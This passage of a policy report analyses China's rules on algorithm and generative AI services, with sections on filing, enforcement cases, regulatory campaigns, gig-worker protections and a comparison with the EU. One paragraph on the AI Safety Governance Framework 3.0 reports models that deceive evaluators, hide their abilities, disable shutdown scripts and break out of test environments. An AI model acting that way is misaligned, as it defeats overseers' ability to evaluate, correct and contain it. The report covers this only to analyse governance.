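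Zhang's reading fits the text of the Interim Measures better. Under Article 23, providers must obtain a licence where a statute or State Council regulation requires one, which implies that the measures do not create a licence requirement themselves. For public chatbots, Sheehan's reading is closer to what happens in practice, because officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline. However, the interviews date from 2024, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing. They also contradicted each other on some points, such as whether provincial offices run the tests or only forward the papers.

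The published numbers do not show how strict the approval is. The news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, and about 45% of them had completed the filing. But research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned a public launch. The CAC publishes only successful filings, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again.

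Under large-model filing, the provider is still responsible for what its chatbot produces after launch, and nothing in the Interim Measures makes the state's acceptance a defence. But the company no longer decides alone whether the model is good enough to launch. On political content in particular, the testers' opinion outweighs its own. The company probably keeps more discretion over emotional dependence and biased advice, if the tests are as focused on content as the lawyers believed. Filing also gives the company a reason to prepare its model for the questions officials are likely to ask, and less reason to look for dangers they do not test.

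### Risks inside and outside the duty

Together the rules cover a wide range of harms from AI services offered to the public. The Interim Measures require steps against illegal content, discrimination in training data and design (Article 4), and minors' overreliance on AI (Article 10). The Deep Synthesis Provisions also cover fraud. A provider's incident-response system should also cover technical failures, whatever their cause.

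Most of these rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The 2022 Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions apply only to internet information services. A bank that uses its own model to summarise loan files therefore does not bear main responsibility under these rules, although data law still applies and the ethics review rules may apply to the model's development.

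The same exemption covers a powerful model while its developer trains and tests it. It also appears to cover a Chinese service that only people abroad can use. It is less clear whether the exemption covers open models. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may not be offering a "service", but a regulator could treat the developer as a technical supporter of the apps that others build with the model.

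The 2022 Provisions, the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures, all in force since 2023 or earlier, do not mention loss of human control, where an AI system acts against instructions and people cannot stop it. Article 3 of the draft on human-like services mentions preventing "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控), but as an aim of state supervision. A regulator could argue that a "complete" mechanism review must check whether a model resists being shut down, but none of the three rules in force explicitly requires providers to test for this.

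### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Official guidance goes further than the binding rules. On 14 September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), which it prepared under the CAC's guidance, according to the CAC's own account, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025) noted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the previous version already showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

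The new framework describes models that seize permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of models that broke out of a test environment into outside systems to improve their scores. Such a breakout can happen before any public service exists, and so before the provider's duty begins.

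The framework calls for defining the separate safety duties of model developers, service providers and users. It has a chapter of guidance for each stage, starting with model development. It therefore addresses developers directly, whereas the binding rules cover them mainly as technical supporters or sellers of a service. The phrase 相关主体安全责任 in its statement of principles means "the safety responsibilities of the relevant parties" and is not the term 主体责任. State television used that term in its summary, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), and said that companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal.

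The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), agreed but called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. That could matter a good deal because Article 7 does not define "complete". An official could point to a risk on the framework's list and ask why a provider's mechanism review had ignored it.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV News that the framework for checking providers combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still lacks routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety guardrails.

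## What happens when a provider falls short, and has the rule changed conduct?

A company that breaches Article 7 of the 2022 Provisions usually has a chance to correct itself before it is fined. Under Article 31, in DigiChina's translation, regulators first apply any statute or State Council regulation that already punishes the conduct. If there is none, they issue a warning or a public criticism and set a deadline for correction. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,400).

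A suspension under Article 31 can cost a provider more than the fine, because a short-video app that cannot publish new clips soon loses viewers and advertising. The article sets no maximum length for the suspension. Fines are low because the Provisions are a departmental rule, and in November 2021 the State Council limited most fines that ministries create by such rules to 100,000 yuan.

Article 31 also covers the ban on addictive models, the duty to explain an algorithm to users and the duty to file. Article 32 covers the duties towards minors, elderly people, workers and consumers but sets no fine of its own, so regulators must find a penalty in another law. They can do this for unfair pricing, which consumer law already addresses. It is much harder when the case involves a food courier without an employment contract, because most labour law does not apply to such workers.

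Under Article 33, if a company obtains a filing number by hiding facts or submitting false material, regulators cancel the filing and issue a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, they also suspend updates and impose a fine in the same range as under Article 31.

### Larger fines under other laws

Because statutes take priority, the penalty for breaching Article 7 depends on which of the eight systems has failed. A company that protects personal data poorly may face a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover under the Personal Information Protection Law. No statute appears to set a comparable fine for failing to review how an algorithm works, so that failure is among the least heavily penalised of the eight.

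The Cybersecurity Law covers network security and illegal content. Under its amended version, in force since 1 January 2026, regulators can fine an operator that fails to stop illegal content up to 500,000 yuan in an ordinary case, 2 million yuan in a serious one and 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious. They can fine the managers directly responsible up to 1 million yuan. The maximum fine for network security failures is also 10 million yuan. The amendment added an article on AI ethics and risk monitoring, but that article assigns tasks to the state and creates no penalty for companies.

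In February 2026, the Beijing internet regulator fined the short-video platform Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan, almost 1,200 times the maximum under Article 31. *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities* (Cao, 2026) reports that the investigation followed a surge of pornographic and vulgar livestreams. The regulator found that Kuaishou had not promptly fixed system vulnerabilities or acted at once to stop illegal content. Its statement, as Cao reports it, refers to cybersecurity obligations and "the law" without naming a statute. The fine is also nearly 12 times the highest single fine in the amended Cybersecurity Law, so the regulator presumably relied on another statute as well or combined several penalties. The findings concern security and content, and nothing in them suggests that the fine was for breaching Article 7.

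### Cases that name algorithm security

Few published cases cite main responsibility for algorithm security, and the clearest one ended without a fine. MLex's *China regulator summons Sanya company over algorithm security lapses* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the internet regulator in Sanya, a city on Hainan island, summoned a local company, which it did not name publicly, for failing to meet its core responsibilities for algorithm security. The regulator told the company to correct the problems immediately, comply with cybersecurity evaluation requirements and complete its algorithm filing by a deadline.

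Better-known cases rest on other duties, even when an algorithm is involved. In September 2025, the Beijing regulator acted against Kuaishou and Weibo because celebrity gossip and trivia had filled their trending lists. It issued warnings, set deadlines for correction and held the people responsible to account, according to Luo and Li's *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (2025). Article 11 of the 2022 Provisions covers such lists, but the official notice on Kuaishou cites main responsibility for managing information content, under the content rules of 2020 (translated in GMT8 Press, *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case*, 2025).

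The AI cases of 2026 are even less connected to Article 7. On 28 April, the CAC announced action against three platforms that had failed to label AI-generated content. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports inquiries, warnings, orders to correct, and penalties for responsible individuals. On 6 July, the CAC published the first results of a campaign on AI applications, which concerned data security and harmful content. Digital Policy Alert lists Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiyu, the company behind the MiniMax models, among those involved.

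Individuals were punished in both the trending-list and labelling cases, although Article 31 penalizes only providers. The person a company names in its filing as responsible for algorithm security may have more to fear from an investigation than the company has from a fine of 100,000 yuan.

The Sanya outcome is typical of Chinese internet regulation. In 2025, local offices of the CAC summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That is about one fine for every 11 summonses. The totals cover all internet rules, so they do not show how many cases involved algorithms.

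### The campaigns of 2022 and 2024–25

Regulators have enforced the algorithm rules mainly through special campaigns, in which many companies inspect themselves at once against a common list of problems. The first began on 8 April 2022, five weeks after the Provisions took effect, and was due to run until early December. The CAC's order, in DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), set five tasks for officials:

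- have companies inspect and correct their own algorithms
- inspect some companies on site, especially large platforms with influence on public opinion
- press companies to file
- "consolidate" main responsibility, by making companies appoint dedicated staff and write internal rules
- set deadlines for correcting whatever the inspections found

The fourth task repeats much of Article 7. It also includes an instruction for companies to use algorithms to spread "positive energy", the official term for uplifting content that supports the Party's line. So in this campaign, fulfilling main responsibility included promoting approved content as well as preventing harm.

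The second campaign was more specific. Four agencies issued the notice on 12 November 2024 and published it on 24 November, and the campaign ran until 14 February 2025. It targeted repetitive recommendations that trap users in "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists, unfair treatment of delivery workers, price discrimination against regular customers, and poor service for groups such as minors and the elderly. According to TechNode, delivery platforms had to disclose how they estimate delivery times, calculate fees and plan routes. The CAC also set up an email address for public complaints.

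The notice came with a checklist, which Cai Ming (蔡明), a lawyer at Guantao, goes through in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. Some items are easy to verify. A shopping platform may not show different users different base prices for the same product, and it must tell users the real reason they could not claim a coupon. For a trending list, the platform must keep logs of the time, each topic's rank and the data behind its popularity score.

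The items on main responsibility are much less exact. By Cai's account, they cover only mechanism review, security assessment of models and data security. For mechanism review and data security, a platform must summarize its systems, technical measures and their results. It must also assess its models regularly, summarize the results, and cooperate with inspections in all three areas. The checklist sets no pass mark and omits ethics review, which Article 7 lists second. Cai notes that it puts more weight than the filing forms do on whether companies carry out their policies. A company that filed a good policy in 2022 and then ignored it would therefore have little to show an inspector. Cai advises companies to keep logs and reports of monitoring, self-assessments, updates and incidents.

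The CAC announced the campaign's results on 22 May 2025. It reported some progress but said problems remained, including unsatisfactory functions and poor-quality recommended content, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). A more positive editorial by the financial outlet Yicai, *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026), said leading platforms had given more weight to "positive energy" content, protected users' choices, diversified recommendations and become more transparent.

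### The 2026 negative list

In January 2026, the Party commission whose office is the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of forbidden algorithm practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and ticket platforms. The editorial describes the list's main targets as opaque algorithms, discrimination and collusion, where algorithms help companies coordinate instead of competing. Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026) reports that the CAC called platforms to a meeting on 3 February and told them to start applying the list. MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reports that 19 major platforms attended.

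On 8 May, the CAC reported that Meituan, Taobao's instant shopping service, JD.com, the ride-hailing company Didi and others had introduced 63 measures. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) lists the main ones. Several platforms promised not to assign orders according to a worker's sex, age or record of accepting orders. Delivery platforms allowed more flexible arrival times and largely stopped fining couriers for lateness. Platforms also promised not to charge customers different prices "under identical transaction conditions" because of their browsing history or willingness to pay.

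The promise on prices leaves platforms considerable discretion. Cai points out that platforms now discriminate mostly through coupons instead of base prices, and that some targeting is legitimate, such as sending coupons for children's goods only to parents. The risk begins when a platform treats people within the same group differently because of income or spending power. A customer who sees only one price cannot tell whether the targeting is legitimate.

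The CAC also admitted that some platforms corrected problems selectively or refused to act until their competitors did. Yicai's editorial calls this "surface compliance" and says bad practices return after each round of punishment. Platforms have an economic reason not to move first, since a delivery company that gives couriers more time may lose impatient customers to one that does not. A rule that binds every platform removes that problem only if companies expect regulators to enforce it on their rivals.

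### Evidence of changed conduct

The changes for couriers are the easiest to follow. Wang Xiaowei (王小伟, 2025) reports in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* that Meituan said in 2025 it would phase out deductions for late delivery by the end of the year. In May 2026, the CAC described such fines as largely gone. *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (中国青年网, 2026) reports that by 10 November, 18 platforms had signed agreements on labour rules and algorithms covering more than 25 million workers, and that Meituan and Taobao had abolished late fines altogether. All three reports rely on companies or officials, but couriers can easily check their pay for deductions, so a false claim would be hard to sustain.

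Meituan also logs couriers out after 12 hours of accumulated work. For the Workers' Daily article *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？*, Jiang Yuqing and Gan Xi (姜雨晴 and 甘皙, 2026) interviewed a courier whom the system had logged out more than 200 times in just over a year. He said he was less tired now. The experts they interviewed wanted a more flexible limit, because fatigue is hard to measure and some couriers want the extra income.

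Other penalties remain. In 财经杂志's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026), a courier in Henan describes arriving at a shop that was open but not taking delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the shop's details. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a platform can have an appeals channel, as the rules require, and still treat a courier unfairly.

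The improvements cannot be attributed to Article 7 alone. The campaign and the negative list addressed delivery work directly, and JD.com's entry into food delivery in early 2025 gave Meituan a commercial reason to keep its couriers content.

Much of the evidence on recommendation algorithms measures success by the state's own standard. At a forum hosted by a CAC bureau in March 2025, Weibo's chief executive said that topics run by media organisations among the top ten trending searches had risen 90% in the second half of 2024. Media outlets were also the source of 96% of that year's trending topics on social and current affairs. Li Zhengwei and colleagues (李政葳, 2025) report these figures in *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* and add that Weibo gives extra weight to original content that the media have labelled. If the figures are right, platforms did change their algorithms under official pressure. The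 figures show that established media became more prominent, but not that the feed became healthier or more varied. Six months after the forum, regulators punished Weibo over the same trending list.

In *从公共镜像到算法商品*, Wu Feng and Wang Bo (吴锋 and 王博, 2025) argue that these lists are still opaque and open to commercial manipulation, and that regulation lags behind. Their concern is partly political, since they see a threat to mainstream values and the Party's control of the media.

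There is much less independent evidence of better outcomes. The research group Ranking Digital Rights found that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had become considerably more transparent, according to Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025). The group's rankings assess what companies disclose and commit to, so they don't measure whether feeds have become less addictive or prices fairer. To test pricing, researchers could search for the same hotel room from accounts with different spending histories, before and after a campaign. None of the official or company announcements reports such a test.

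### Criticisms, replies and the European alternative

The checklist, the negative list and the Internet Society of China's 2025 standard on recommendation algorithms partly address the complaint that Article 7 is vague. But the standard is voluntary, and the added detail mostly concerns particular harms, so it does little to define what a complete mechanism review involves.

The small fines are harder to defend by themselves, but defenders can point to suspensions and the much larger penalties in other laws. In July 2026, the market regulator fined the travel company Ctrip 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position, and in September its Beijing office opened investigations into four other travel platforms over high commissions and opaque algorithms. These penalties may well deter large companies from harmful conduct, but they give companies no particular reason to maintain the internal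 systems that Article 7 requires. According to Yicai's editorial, regulators plan to add fines in proportion to a company's size or gains when lawmakers revise the E-Commerce Law.

A third criticism is that the duty encourages platforms to remove or bury too much. The trending-list cases support this criticism, because regulators punished platforms for showing a lot of celebrity gossip, most of which is legal. Platforms face no comparable penalty for showing too little. Article 14 forbids using algorithms to block information to influence public opinion, but a company that hides gossip to please the regulator is unlikely to be punished for it. Officials would defend this pressure on platforms by saying that a trending list shapes what the whole country talks about, so its operator should answer for its quality.

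Critics also object that the regulator depends on what companies report about themselves. Officials can check those reports through on-site inspections and their own assessments, but the public sees few of the results. Zhao Jingwu (赵, 2025) defends limited disclosure in a newspaper commentary, arguing that drivers need to know a car's safety record and fuel consumption, not how to build its engine. The analogy is reasonable, but car buyers can usually rely on independent tests.

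The European Union's Digital Services Act requires such outside tests. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their own services, including their recommendation algorithms, much as Chinese providers do. They must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold them other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond to the recommendations. Platforms must publish the audit report, with confidential passages removed, within three months of receiving it. The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

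ByteDance is subject to both European and Chinese rules. In Europe, an outside auditor examines TikTok and the public can read the report, while in China, Douyin writes a self-assessment that only officials see. The closest Chinese equivalent to the European audit is the compliance audit for personal data, which a company may carry out itself. European audits have weaknesses too, because the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors still lack settled standards for judging whether a risk assessment is good. But researchers can challenge the published reports.

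### The 2026 draft on gig workers

On 8 October 2026, the labour ministry published draft measures that would replace some of the general language with specific duties. Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026) reports about 84 million workers in "new forms of employment", including couriers and ride-hailing drivers. The draft would address the gap that Article 32 leaves by protecting workers whom a platform manages but does not formally employ.

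Article 20 of the 2022 Provisions only requires platforms to protect workers' rights and to "establish and perfect" the algorithms for orders, pay and hours. The draft treats an algorithm as a labour rule, like a company handbook, and restricts how platforms may use it. Xinhua's Chinese-language report sets out the draft's main requirements. A platform may not use markedly abnormal data as a general performance standard, so it could not set delivery times by its fastest couriers. A person must review any algorithmic decision to stop sending a worker orders or close an account before it takes effect. When a worker disputes pay, hours, a rating or a closed account, a person must reply within 48 hours.

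An inspector could check from a platform's records whether it met that time limit, which is rarely possible with Article 7. The limit is also stricter than some current promises. In the November agreements, the ride-hailing company T3 promised to answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours.

The draft would also bring in outside supervision. Huang Kun, a labour researcher, told China Youth Daily that trade unions could monitor the rules and government departments could review whether an algorithm is reasonable. According to 财经杂志, the internet regulator would lead the supervision of algorithms. In Yicai's report on the draft, Huang argues that its narrow scope restrains platforms without obstructing innovation, because it covers only algorithms that affect matters such as workers' pay, privacy and appeals.

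The comment period closed on 8 November. The measures would be a departmental rule, like the 2022 Provisions, so any new fines would probably be capped at a similarly low level. CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that financial pressures, differing work arrangements and enforcement difficulties could limit the measures' effect.
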